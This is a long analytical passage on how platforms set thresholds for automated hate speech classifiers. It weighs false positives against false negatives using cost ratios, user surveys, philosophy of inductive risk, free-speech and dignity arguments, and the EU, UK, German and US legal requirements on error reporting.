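In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) propose a rule for choosing which posts to review that takes the queue into account. It compares the estimated harm a review would prevent, over the time people are likely to view the post, with the delay the review would cause for other posts. The longer the queue of similar posts, the more harm a review must prevent to be worthwhile. In their simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue, although the model assumes that reviewers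 never make mistakes.

Lykouris and Weng also point out that classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions, so if a platform never reviews certain kinds of posts, its classifier can't learn that it has been misclassifying them. They therefore reserve some reviews for the posts the classifier would learn most from, even if reviewing other posts would prevent more harm that day. To avoid using up reviewers' time, they allow only one such post to wait at a time.

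### Capping false positives

A platform can avoid stating costs by using the Neyman-Pearson approach, which caps the false positive rate and minimises false negatives within that limit. This makes sense if the platform wants to promise that it will wrongly flag no more than, say, 5% of harmless posts. The cap still implies a judgment about the relative costs of the two errors, which changes with the prevalence of hate speech.

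With a 5% cap, the platform flags every one of the thousand posts that scores above 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 adds about 1.4 wrong flags for each extra catch, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 1.4 times as bad as a wrong flag. If the prevalence fell from 10% to 0.29%, the same cap would still allow a threshold of 0.5, but the platform would wrongly flag about 55 extra posts for each extra catch. It would then be treating a miss as at least 55 times as bad as a wrong flag.

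### The costs hidden in F1

Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest F1, the measure that combines precision and recall. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all hateful posts).

Flagging one more post that has probability *p* of being hate speech adds, on average, 2*p* to the numerator of F1 and 1 to its denominator. This raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1. To maximize F1, the platform should therefore flag posts from most to least likely until *p* falls to half of F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for calibrated scores the best threshold is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach.

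The implied cost ratio follows from that threshold:

| Best attainable F1 | Best threshold | Implied cost of a miss, if a wrong flag costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 9 |

For calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest achievable F1, so it can't exceed 0.5. Anyone who maximises F1 is therefore treating a miss as at least as bad as a wrong flag, and a platform that considers wrong removals worse shouldn't use it to choose a threshold for deletion. The weight F1 gives to misses relative to wrong flags also depends on how good the classifier is. A platform that replaced a good classifier with a poor one would treat misses as much worse than before, even if the harm from each error hadn't changed.

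A classifier that gives every post the same score gets its highest expected F1 by flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues also show that the decision on one post can depend on the others in the same batch. A post with a 10% chance of being hateful might be flagged if it is the most suspicious in its batch. If there are many other posts and each has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3, the threshold is about 1/3, and the 10% post stays up. A threshold set by a fixed cost ratio doesn't depend on the other posts.

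Accuracy always gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at two of them.

### Asking users about the costs

Researchers can find a cost ratio by asking social media users. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, asked 136 people to judge how an invented platform had handled 40 tweets, half of them hateful. Eight tweets each showed a correct flag, a correct pass, a false positive, a false negative and a decision deferred to a moderator.

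Participants said whether they agreed with each decision and how strongly. Half of them could answer with any positive number, a method known as magnitude estimation. Someone who disagrees twice as strongly with one decision as with another should give it a number twice as large. The researchers then rescaled each person's answers so that the largest was 100. The other half used a scale from 1 to 100. Negative values in the table mean disagreement:

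| SocialNet's decision | Magnitude estimation | 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged a hateful post | 18.15 | 77.00 |
| Correctly passed a harmless post | 36.32 | 86.31 |
| Wrongly flagged a harmless post | −16.69 | −51.00 |
| Missed a hateful post | −28.08 | −62.43 |
| Deferred to a moderator | −4.82 | −16.37 |

Participants disagreed with misses 1.7 times as strongly as with wrong flags on the first scale, and 1.2 times as strongly on the second. The paper's discussion nevertheless concludes that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished, which these results don't support. *Value-Sensitive Rejection of Machine Learning Predictions for Hate Speech Detection* (Lammerts, 2022), a thesis on the same survey, concludes that participants considered misses worse.

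The ratio applies to a mild sanction, in which SocialNet moved flagged posts down the feed, where people could still find them. The pilot had described removal, but the researchers changed this because it might be controversial. Participants would probably have objected more to wrong flags if SocialNet had deleted the posts. They also answered as ordinary readers, and people whose posts had been removed or people targeted by hate speech might have given very different numbers.

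Agreement among participants also depended on the scale. With magnitude estimation, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.92 for misses, 0.39 for wrong flags and −0.31 for deferrals. On the 100-point scale, it was at most 0.14 for any kind of decision. The overall alpha of 0.78 for magnitude estimation is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because people can produce a high figure just by approving of correct decisions and disapproving of wrong ones.

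### From ratings to a threshold

The same ratings can give quite different thresholds. If only errors count, the threshold for moving a post down the feed is 16.69 / (16.69 + 28.08), or 0.37. If correct decisions count too, the gap between a correct pass and a wrong flag is 53.01, and the gap between a correct flag and a miss is 46.23. The threshold is then 53.01 / (53.01 + 46.23), or 0.53, and wrong flags become the worse error because participants valued correct passes so highly.

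The choice matters even more for deferral. These ranges apply the cost rule to the magnitude estimates, assuming calibrated scores and reviewers who decide correctly:

| What counts | Threshold without review | Posts to send to review |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.71 |
| Errors and the software's correct decisions | 0.53 | None |
| Errors and all correct decisions, including reviewers' | 0.53 | 0.10 to 0.91 |

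Lammerts and colleagues first used the method in the middle row. They applied it to three classifiers and two sets of tweets, one from the same source as the training data and one from a different source. In five of the six tests, total value was highest when the classifier decided every post. Even when the classifier was right only about 64% of the time, deferring posts to people didn't seem worthwhile.

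This result probably comes from the kind of inconsistent baseline Elkan warned about. A correct decision by the software scored 18 or 36 points, while a deferred post always scored −4.82, even if the moderator then made the same correct decision. Participants may have taken the moderator's eventual decision into account, but their low rating looks more like a reaction to the wait, during which the post stayed visible for up to 24 hours.

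The researchers then gave correct decisions a value of zero, which avoided the problem. On tweets from the familiar source, the best policy deferred 20% to 32% of posts, depending on the classifier. The confidence threshold for letting the software decide was 0.79 to 0.83, and the software was correct on 92% to 93% of the posts it kept. On tweets from the new source, the best policy deferred at least 98%.

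Using these values also changed which classifier came out best:

| Classifier | Accuracy, familiar source | Value, familiar source | Accuracy, new source | Value, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.3% | 4,325 | 63.1% | 4,404 |
| DistilBERT | 85.3% | 5,172 | 64.3% | 4,213 |
| Convolutional neural network | 84.5% | 5,460 | 62.4% | 5,291 |

The convolutional network had the lowest accuracy on both sets but the highest value. People would make nearly all the decisions on the new source, so the network's lead there is little evidence about the quality of its own decisions. The ranking was also different in the thesis, which used the same ratings. There, DistilBERT had the highest value on the familiar source and logistic regression had the highest on the new one. The study is good evidence that error costs can change the choice of classifier, but weak evidence for choosing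 any of these three.

Some later work assumes the costs of errors instead of asking people about them. Escobar Díaz and colleagues state that false negatives have greater social and ethical consequences than false positives, and adjust the threshold accordingly. They may be right, but a threshold calculated from an assumed cost ratio is only as well supported as the assumption.

### Can the two harms be compared at all?

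A critic could reject the whole calculation because losing a post and being attacked have no common scale. When a filter removes someone's memorial post, that person loses a chance to speak. Someone who reads that people like them should die may feel unsafe or stop taking part in public life. It isn't obvious that any number of wrongful removals adds up to the harm of one such attack.

The usual reply is that every threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody states it. A platform that uses 0.5 for the thousand posts, instead of 0.8 or 0.3, is acting as if a miss were between 1.4 and 7.5 times as bad as a wrong flag. A platform that refuses to choose a ratio still makes the comparison, because it has to decide what to do with each post.

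This reply is correct about what platforms do, but it doesn't show that the harms are comparable. A platform that picked its threshold at random would also have an implied ratio, and nobody would think it measured anything. The survey doesn't settle the question either. People gave numbers when asked, but the two scales produced different ratios, and so did two ways of counting the same answers.

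There may also be no single exact ratio. Suppose someone can't say whether 90 wrong flags are worse than 12 misses. If the two were exactly equally bad, removing one wrong flag should settle the question. Most people would probably still be unsure at 89, or at 80, which suggests that their values narrow the ratio to a range at best.

When nobody can defend a single ratio, Flores and colleagues propose evaluating classifiers by their average cost over a plausible range of ratios. A range can also guide decisions about posts. Suppose everyone involved accepts that the right ratio lies between 4:1 and 1:3, which puts the threshold between 0.8 and 0.25. Of the thousand posts, the 64 in the top band are 86% likely to be hateful and should come down at any ratio in that range. The 875 that score 0.5 or below are at most 12% likely to be hateful and should stay up. The ratio affects only the remaining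 61 posts, which the platform could send to reviewers. A critic who rejects even this range would need some other reason, such as a right or a duty, to prefer one threshold to another.

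## Which error should be preferred, and on what grounds?

Anyone who sets a threshold needs a reason to treat one error as worse than the other. People who would rather miss some hate speech usually appeal to free speech and to the criminal courts' practice of giving defendants the benefit of the doubt. Those who would rather remove some harmless posts usually appeal to the harm that hate speech does to its targets. Data can't settle that disagreement, and philosophers have long argued about whether the people who produce the data can avoid taking a side.

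### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this risk forces scientists to make ethical judgments. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. In moderation, the hypothesis is "this post is hateful", and a platform should want more evidence before it bans someone than before it sends the post to a reviewer.

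Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that accepting hypotheses isn't a scientist's job. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of active virus. The probability might be high enough to vaccinate a pet monkey but too low to vaccinate a child, so no single verdict suits both the vet and the doctor. Jeffrey thought the scientist should give both the same probability and let each weigh the consequences.

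Jeffrey's division of labour resembles one in which a developer supplies a calibrated score and each platform applies its own threshold. A post that scores 0.6 might be removed from a children's game and left up on a history forum, without the developer having to say which error is worse. Models that return only a verdict, such as LlamaGuard 3, don't let platforms set their own thresholds.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that to say a probability is 0.8 is to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.8, which again requires enough evidence. Suppose a developer checks 100 posts that score about 0.8 and finds that 80 are hateful. The 95% confidence interval runs from 72% to 88%, so calling the score calibrated means deciding that a sample of 100 is large enough. Jeffrey counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, but answered that scientists don't need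 to accept hypotheses about probabilities either. The developer could publish the whole range, but moderation software has to compare a single number with the threshold, so somebody still has to pick one. More recently, Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defended Rudner's conclusion on practical grounds, partly because of the form in which advisers have to report their results.

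### Value judgments in the labels

A more serious problem for Jeffrey's division arises before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists also risk error when they classify their evidence. Her example was a study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and reported in 1978 how many had developed liver tumours. Pathologists re-examined the liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and each review produced different counts. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review couldn't agree on every slide, so they decided by majority vote.

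A pathologist in a dioxin study who classifies every borderline growth as harmless will make few false positives but more false negatives. Dioxin will then look safer than it is, and regulators may allow too much of it. Classifying every borderline growth as cancer has the opposite effect and may impose needless costs on industry. Regulators who later receive only a probability of cancer can't easily tell how the pathologist classified the borderline growths.

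Hate speech labels have the same problem. Tonneau and colleagues had three people label each tweet and let the majority decide, but they could have required only one vote or all three. The table shows how often a post would receive the label "hateful" under each rule, if the annotators decided independently:

| Chance that each annotator says "hateful" | One vote is enough | Majority | All three must agree |
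|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 10% | 1% |
| 40% | 78% | 35% | 6% |
| 60% | 94% | 65% | 22% |

A classifier calibrated to the first rule would score the post in the middle row 0.78, and one calibrated to the last would score it 0.06. A platform with a threshold of 0.5 would remove the post under the first rule and leave it up under the last, even though the annotators and their opinions are the same.

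Training can shift scores too. If a developer triples the penalty for errors on hateful posts, the score that minimises the average penalty for a post with probability *p* of being hateful is 3*p* / (3*p* + 1 − *p*), so a post with a 40% chance scores 0.67. A platform that also lowers its threshold because it considers misses worse will count the same concern twice. Karaca, in a philosophical analysis of binary classifiers, argues that the data alone don't determine which model to build, so developers must make social value judgments when they set the penalties for errors.

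Better agreement among annotators doesn't remove these judgments. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes how 20 senior moderators sorted posts about hostility between men and women into four levels of risk, following a policy written by content-safety experts. Inspectors checked a random 10% of each batch, and moderators redid the labels until agreement exceeded 95%. Such high agreement suggests that the moderators applied the policy consistently, but it can't show that the experts drew the line between "controversial" and "hostile" in the right place.

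Jeffrey's division therefore only partly works. A platform can set its own threshold, and it can correct for a weighted penalty if the developer discloses the weight. If the developer also releases each annotator's vote, the platform can choose its own voting rule. But it can't easily correct for the annotators' view of what counts as an attack. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019), a later defence of the argument from inductive risk, maintains that formal methods can't resolve the trade-offs involved, so choosing between the two errors takes a moral argument.

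### The case for accepting more missed hate speech

The best-known ratio of errors comes from criminal law. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Applying this threshold literally to the thousand invented posts would rule out removing posts in any of the four score bands, since only 86% of those in the top band are hateful.

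In *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that courts will make mistakes whatever the rule, and that wrongly restricting speech is usually worse than wrongly permitting it, so the rules should lean towards permitting it. His reason was that a law against harmful speech can also deter people from saying things the law permits, because they can't be sure that a court will judge them correctly. Lawyers call this a chilling effect.

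American defamation law shows how a preference for one kind of error works. Public figures can win damages for a false statement only if the speaker acted with malice. Chiao and Harel (2023) explain in *Content Moderation Online* that this rule makes sense if discouraging people from discussing public affairs would be worse than leaving some damaged reputations without a remedy.

On a platform, chilling effects would make a false positive more harmful than the loss of one post. Someone who hears that Facebook removed a picture about residential schools may decide not to post about the subject. The platform's error rates would then look better, because there would be fewer such posts to remove by mistake.

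### Does a rule for criminal trials suit a deleted post?

Blackstone wrote about punishments that included death, but most moderation decisions have much milder consequences. A platform can restore a post, as Meta did with the wampum belt picture, though by then people may have lost interest in the subject. A permanent ban is closer to a punishment, especially for someone who earns a living on the platform.

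Missing a hateful post also differs from acquitting a guilty person. By the time of a trial, the crime has already happened, and an acquittal doesn't make it worse. A hateful post keeps reaching people for as long as it stays up, so missing it allows more of the same harm. This makes misses more serious relative to wrong removals than Blackstone's ratio would suggest.

On the other hand, a defendant gets a hearing and a lawyer, while a classifier may delete a post in less than a second, before the author can respond. Because the classifier's score already reflects how uncertain the evidence is, the lack of a hearing justifies a higher threshold for removal only if it makes a wrong removal more harmful, for instance because the author can't get the post back.

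Blackstone's ratio also protects people from the state, which can imprison its opponents. Platforms don't have that power, but the largest can keep a view from reaching hundreds of millions of people. Chiao and Harel point out that someone whose country bans a publication could traditionally find it in another, whereas a global platform can block a post everywhere at once.

These comparisons support treating a wrong removal as worse than missed hate speech in some cases, particularly when the sanction is severe and hard to reverse. They don't support a ten-to-one ratio for removing a post. Rudner's principle also counts against using that ratio, since the evidence required should depend on the consequences of a mistake.

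### The case for accepting more wrong removals

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) that hate speech attacks people's standing as equal members of society. In a decent society, members of minorities can go to work or send their children to school without having to wonder whether others accept them. Waldron calls this confidence "assurance", and thinks everyone's ordinary behaviour helps provide it. People who use hate speech undermine it by telling their targets that they aren't welcome and telling others who share their hatred that they aren't alone.

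If Waldron is right, harm can build up across many posts. A single slur may do little to someone's standing, but a page full of them suggests that the people in charge tolerate such attacks. A platform that counts the harm of each miss separately could then underestimate the total harm of its false negatives.

Waldron distinguishes an attack on someone's dignity from an offence to their feelings. His argument therefore gives little support to a threshold so low that it removes many merely offensive posts, the kind that classifiers most often confuse with hate speech. It better supports acting on weaker evidence against the worst attacks, such as claims that a group is subhuman. It also gives a reason to worry about some false positives, because a platform that deletes a gay user's post for containing a reclaimed slur may itself make that person feel unwelcome.

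People who favour more removal can also appeal to free speech. Free Press, an American advocacy group, told the US Federal Trade Commission that hate speech, harassment and threats that platforms fail to remove discourage many people from taking part online at all. If so, a false negative can silence people too. Suppose a hateful post reaches 1,000 members of the group it attacks, and 1% of them each hold back one post. The false negative then prevents ten posts, while wrongly removing a harmless post directly removes one.

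Those numbers are invented, and Free Press was arguing for moderation, not reporting a measurement. Either kind of silence is hard to measure because researchers can't count posts that people decided not to write. A missed hateful post may deter more people than a wrongful removal, since it can affect everyone who sees it, while often only the author notices a removal. But a vague rule can deter people who have never had a post removed.

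Removing more posts can also silence the people a platform is trying to protect. *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, a report by the US Federal Trade Commission, warns that blocking more content that might incite extremist violence can also block members of victimised communities who are discussing how to deal with it. Either error can silence members of these groups, so it is misleading to describe false positives as harming only free speech and false negatives as harming only safety.

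### Choosing error rates at scale

In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. A month later the *New York Times* reported that the company's automated systems were hampering volunteers who sewed masks for medical workers. BuzzFeed found that Facebook was still making money from scammers' mask advertisements. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) uses the case to show that a large platform will always make both errors, even with a rule that sounds simple.

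Douek argues that platforms used to treat moderation mainly as a question of individual rights, with a strong presumption that a post should stay up unless it fell into a forbidden category. She thinks the principles of proportionality and probability have replaced this approach. Under proportionality, a platform weighs speech against other interests, and a greater restriction needs a stronger justification. Under probability, it accepts that some share of its decisions will be wrong and asks which error rates are reasonable and which errors to prefer.

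In 2020 platforms openly chose to accept more mistakes than usual during the pandemic because they judged that moderating badly would do less harm than not moderating. Douek thinks platforms make this kind of choice all the time without announcing it, and should be much more candid about their error rates.

Douek's argument describes moderation at this scale convincingly, since nobody can promise correct decisions on billions of posts, but it doesn't establish which error rates are reasonable. Because people disagree about most rules for online speech, she focuses largely on how platforms make those rules. That gives a platform with a good process and two defensible thresholds no way to choose between them.

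In a later article, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) takes the idea further and calls it "accountability theatre" to rely on users' rights to have individual decisions reviewed. She argues that platforms make so many decisions so quickly that correcting them one at a time can't fix the system, and she wants regulators to look at the choices platforms make before any particular case arises. The threshold is one such choice, since raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the outcome for every post that scores in between, whether or not anyone appeals.

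Douek says the standard picture of moderation treats it as a kind of court system, and cites eight works for this. Klonick, who wrote one of them, replies in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that nobody holds this view and that scholars have described moderation as a complex system for two decades. She worries that if lawmakers come to see individual appeals and systemic oversight as alternatives, users could lose procedural protections that took years to win. She also objects to Douek's proposal for a new government agency to oversee the least visible parts of moderation.

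Klonick is right that appeals are part of the system, though she may overstate how far Douek wants to abandon them, since Douek writes of expanding the available tools beyond appeals. Appeals can also affect the best threshold. Suppose a wrong removal does 4 units of harm if it is permanent and 1 if the platform quickly reverses it, while a miss does 1. Without appeals, the best threshold is 0.8. If appeals quickly reverse half of all wrong removals, the average harm of a wrong removal falls to 2.5 and the best threshold falls to 0.71. A platform with slow or unreliable appeals therefore has less justification for removing doubtful posts.

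Douek is right that appeals don't help people who never appeal and do nothing about hateful posts that nobody reports.

### Acting before or after people see a post

Chiao and Harel compare preventing speech with responding to it afterwards. A platform can block a post before it reaches an audience, or let it appear and then remove it, criticise it or sanction the author. They argue that blocking makes more sense when misses are unusually harmful, and acting afterwards when wrong decisions against innocent speakers are unusually harmful.

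Failing to block a post that urges someone to commit suicide could lead to a death, while wrongly blocking a post would usually suppress something of little value. Chiao and Harel therefore see a strong case for blocking such posts in advance. They see a much weaker case for letting a government block "disinformation", because it might use the power to hide criticism.

They also argue that the number of harmful posts can justify a filter even if each wrong removal is much worse than each miss. In the example of the thousand invented posts, if a wrong removal counts as 4 units of harm and a miss as 1, leaving everything up causes 100 units, because the platform misses all 100 hateful posts. Removing the posts that score above 0.8 reduces the total to 81. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would raise it to 200, so the argument supports having some filter but not making it stricter.

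Chiao and Harel's most unusual argument is that a platform might not want to block all hate speech even if its detection were perfect. Publicly condemning an offender can remind people why they have a rule against hatred. Arguments over particular cases also let society revise its rules, and people have often come to accept speech that once seemed intolerable.

The second point is stronger than the first. Views about what counts as harassment or bad taste change, and a filter that blocks borderline posts before anyone sees them makes its own mistakes hard to notice. But using hate speech to educate the public means that its targets are harmed so that everyone else can learn. Chiao and Harel acknowledge that this reasoning, taken far enough, sacrifices individuals to build collective feeling. The educational benefit also depends on the public hearing about the case, and most removals happen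 without public discussion.

### What do people want platforms to do?

Surveys find considerable agreement about extreme hate speech and much less about where to draw the line. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) asked 1,390 people in Germany and 1,232 in the United States to judge eight invented social media posts each in early 2019. Among those who saw "Women should be killed", 87% of the Germans and 83% of the Americans rated it very or extremely hateful. For "Women are just different from men", the figures were 5% and 2%.

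Support for sanctions rose with the severity of the post, but people generally preferred deleting it or doing nothing. Permanent bans, job dismissals and prison sentences had no broad support, even for extreme hate speech. This fits Rudner's principle that a more serious consequence requires a stronger case.

In December 2023, Solomon, Hall and colleagues asked 3,357 people in the United States what they would do with various hostile posts if they ran the platform (*Illusory interparty disagreement*, 2024). Participants chose to remove 60.4% of the posts targeting Black people, 58.6% of those targeting Jews, 54.8% of those targeting Palestinians and 54.6% of those targeting white people. Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed on which posts to prioritize for removal, although only Democrats prioritized posts targeting Palestinians over those targeting white people.

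The parties differed more on how much to remove. Democrats were usually about 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to act, and the gap reached 24.9 points for removing dehumanising posts. If each party designed a classifier, the two would rank posts in a similar order but set different thresholds.

Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues ran two experiments, with 5,130 and 3,734 participants, and found limited demand for moderating toxic speech (*Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*). *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* reviews earlier work and reports that researchers disagree about how much it matters which group a post attacks.

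A survey of more than 13,500 people in ten countries came closer to asking about the trade-off. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly preferring free speech) to 100 (strongly preferring protection from harm). Tech Policy Press' *What People Want From Platforms Isn't What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling* reports averages of 56.3 in South Africa, 41.8 in Greece and 37.4 in Sweden. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports that most people in democracies want platforms that reduce hate speech and abuse, but that there is no universal consensus on every trade-off with free expression.

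### What can public preference justify?

None of these figures measures how many errors people would tolerate. Munzert and colleagues and Solomon and colleagues showed people a post and asked what should happen to it, not how many harmless posts a platform may delete to catch one more hateful one. A person might want every call for violence removed and still object to a classifier that deletes three jokes for each call for violence it finds. The 100-point scale doesn't give a ratio either, since someone who answers 50 hasn't said that one miss is as bad as one wrong removal. Lammerts and colleagues did ask about errors, but only for a mild sanction, and respondents' answers gave different ratios on different scales.

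Surveys can still rule out some policies. If hardly anyone supports permanent bans even for clear hate speech, a platform will struggle to defend automatic bans based on a doubtful score. Agreement that threats are more severe than insults also supports a lower threshold for threats.

Public opinion is a weaker guide for posts of middling severity, where the threshold matters most. In a University of Mannheim press release, Munzert said there was no social consensus that would allow generally accepted decisions, but the published study reports a consensus on sanctioning extreme hate speech. Both can be true, because people may agree about death threats and disagree about posts that call for deporting Muslims.

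Majority preference also has a fairness problem, because most survey participants can prefer either error without expecting to suffer from it. In a representative survey, a group that makes up 2% of the population gives 2% of the answers, even if it receives half of the hate speech. People whose dialect a classifier often mistakes for abuse are also represented only in proportion to their numbers.

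People may also judge the errors differently depending on whose speech is at stake. Munzert and colleagues found that participants were more tolerant of hateful posts from their own ideological camp. Solomon and colleagues found no such effect of the poster's party, so it's unclear how widespread the bias is. Where it exists, people who prefer fewer false positives may partly be trying to protect their own side. Researchers could reduce this bias by asking people to choose error rates without telling them whose posts the errors would affect.

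### Who should set the tolerance?

A platform has the scores and the labelled posts, can change a threshold within hours, and has a commercial interest in the result. *Probably Speech, Maybe Free* (Ananny, 2019) describes probability as a form of power that platforms have an interest in keeping obscure. Users can read a rule against hate speech, but usually not the threshold that determines how often the platform acts on it. Chiao and Harel add that strict filtering in advance gives a few executives the power to shape norms about politics, sex and identity.

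Elected governments have a better claim to settle disputes about values, and they can force platforms to disclose their error rates. But governments are also frequent targets of the speech they would regulate. Chiao and Harel suggest that anyone tempted to trust a central authority with "misinformation" should imagine people with very different views taking control of it. A hate speech threshold fails this test if it looks safe only while one's own side is in charge. The test also applies to platforms, since a company's owner or politics can change.

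People also disagree about who should be responsible. The Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* draws on a 2024 survey in eight countries. The ten-country survey found no clear international view on who should be responsible for a balanced online environment, according to heise online's *Social media*. Participants in Germany tended to assign responsibility to platforms and the state, and only 11% said citizens should be responsible for acting against hate speech.

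Users could instead set their own thresholds for what they see. This comes closest to Jeffrey's proposal, because one score could serve people with different values. Someone who can't stand slurs could hide every post that scores above 0.3, and a researcher who studies extremism could hide nothing. A false positive would then hide a post from one reader, who could change the setting.

Personal settings can't prevent every harm, though. If a post urges others to attack a mosque, hiding it from Muslims doesn't make them safer. On Waldron's argument, personal settings also can't protect a person's standing, because it depends on what other people read and believe. Jhaver and Zhang (2023) surveyed 984 American adults for *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?* and found that people who thought harmful content affected others badly were less likely to prefer personal controls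 to platform-wide moderation, while supporters of free speech were more likely to prefer them.

Karaca holds that developers should assess errors by the values of a classifier's intended users, but in moderation it isn't obvious who those users are. The platform buys or builds the classifier, while the people who lose posts or read threats usually have no say in it. Lammerts and colleagues likewise note that the value of a decision depends on whose standpoint one takes.

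The most defensible arrangement probably divides the decision among users, platforms and governments. Users can set their own tolerance for posts that mainly harm the people who read them, such as crude insults. A platform needs a common threshold for threats, incitement and other posts that harm people who never see them. It should set that threshold with advice from the groups most exposed to each type of error, because neither its own interests nor a general survey will represent those groups well. Governments can set outer limits and require platforms to publish the results, which gives the state less room to punish its critics than choosing the threshold itself would.

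### Lowering the stakes

A platform can make the choice easier by using milder sanctions, such as putting a warning on a doubtful post instead of deleting it. Disagreement about the right ratio of errors matters less when neither error is very bad.

Milder sanctions have drawbacks too. A platform will probably use them more often than severe ones, so more people will experience an error. Publicly labelling a post "hateful" may also hurt an innocent author more than quietly removing it would, because the author's friends see the accusation. Wording such as "some readers may find this offensive" is a weaker accusation.

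Moving a post down the feed avoids the public accusation, but the author may never find out and so can't appeal. Each mistake is then less harmful but more likely to last. For the worst posts, a mild sanction mostly shifts the harm to the targets, because a death threat can still frighten the person it names when it carries a warning label.

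## What does the law require of automated moderation's accuracy?

Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom sets a maximum false positive or false negative rate for hate speech detection. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) didn't either, and the United States leaves the choice almost entirely to platforms. The numbers that lawmakers and regulators have set for hate speech are mostly deadlines, which a platform can meet while making many mistakes.

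| | Limit on error rates for hate speech | Error that carries more legal risk | What platforms must disclose about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act | None | Misses, once a platform knows about an illegal post | Accuracy, precision, recall and reversed decisions |
| UK, Online Safety Act | None | Probably misses | Whatever the regulator requires of certain large services |
| Germany, NetzDG (largely replaced in 2024) | None | Misses | Numbers of complaints and removals |
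| United States | None | Little risk from either | No general federal duty |

### What "accuracy" means in the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools. The Act doesn't define accuracy. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) warns that platforms could therefore choose whichever measure and test data suited them best. Plain accuracy would be attractive because it looks high whenever hate speech is rare.

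Wei and colleagues argued that "accuracy" in the DSA should mean precision and recall. They compared the DSA with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which also requires "accuracy" without defining it. Expert guidelines that influenced the AI Act noted that accuracy may not be the best measure for every application, and mentioned false positives and false negatives as alternatives.

They then linked each error to a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A false positive interferes with freedom of expression, while a false negative leaves discriminatory content in place. A single figure combining the two would not show whether a platform removes too much or too little. The Charter also protects the freedom to run a business, so the law shouldn't demand needlessly expensive tests. Wei and colleagues proposed using classifier scores to choose which posts to sample, which makes recall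 cheaper to estimate.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now requires all three measures. Platforms must use separate rows for each type of moderation system, so a platform with a dedicated hate speech classifier should report figures for that classifier. The largest platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language. Their first reports in this format were due by the end of February 2026.

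The instructions call for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", which is confusing because recall also depends on the posts the software missed. None of those are among the removed posts, so a platform that took the phrase literally would always report 100% recall. The phrase presumably refers to the systems that remove content automatically, but a platform still has to decide where to look for the posts they missed. This may be one reason the first recall figures were so hard to compare.

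A platform that corrects an error or changes its method of calculation can publish a new version of its report. It must mark the new version clearly and keep the old one public for at least five years, so readers can check whether an improvement came from a better classifier or a different calculation.

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) says the new format makes it easy to compare the number of moderation decisions across platforms. This is less useful than being able to compare error rates, since a higher number can mean that a platform's users post more hate speech, that the platform finds more of it, or that it removes more harmless posts.

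### Rights for the people affected

Article 14 of the DSA requires a platform to enforce its rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. This applies to a platform's own rules as well as to national law. A platform therefore can't justify careless removals just because its terms allow them, but the article sets no numerical limit on wrong removals.

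Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post must tell the author why. It has to name the law or rule it applied, say whether software detected the post or made the decision, and explain how to challenge the decision. The duty also covers moving a post down people's feeds, which the author might otherwise not notice. The platform doesn't have to reveal the post's score or the threshold, so an author may know that software made the decision but not how uncertain it was.

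Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain about a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform can't decide them by automated means alone. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain, so the right covers both false positives and false negatives. But staff could still defer to the software's original result, and the article doesn't require a fresh review by someone who hasn't seen the score.

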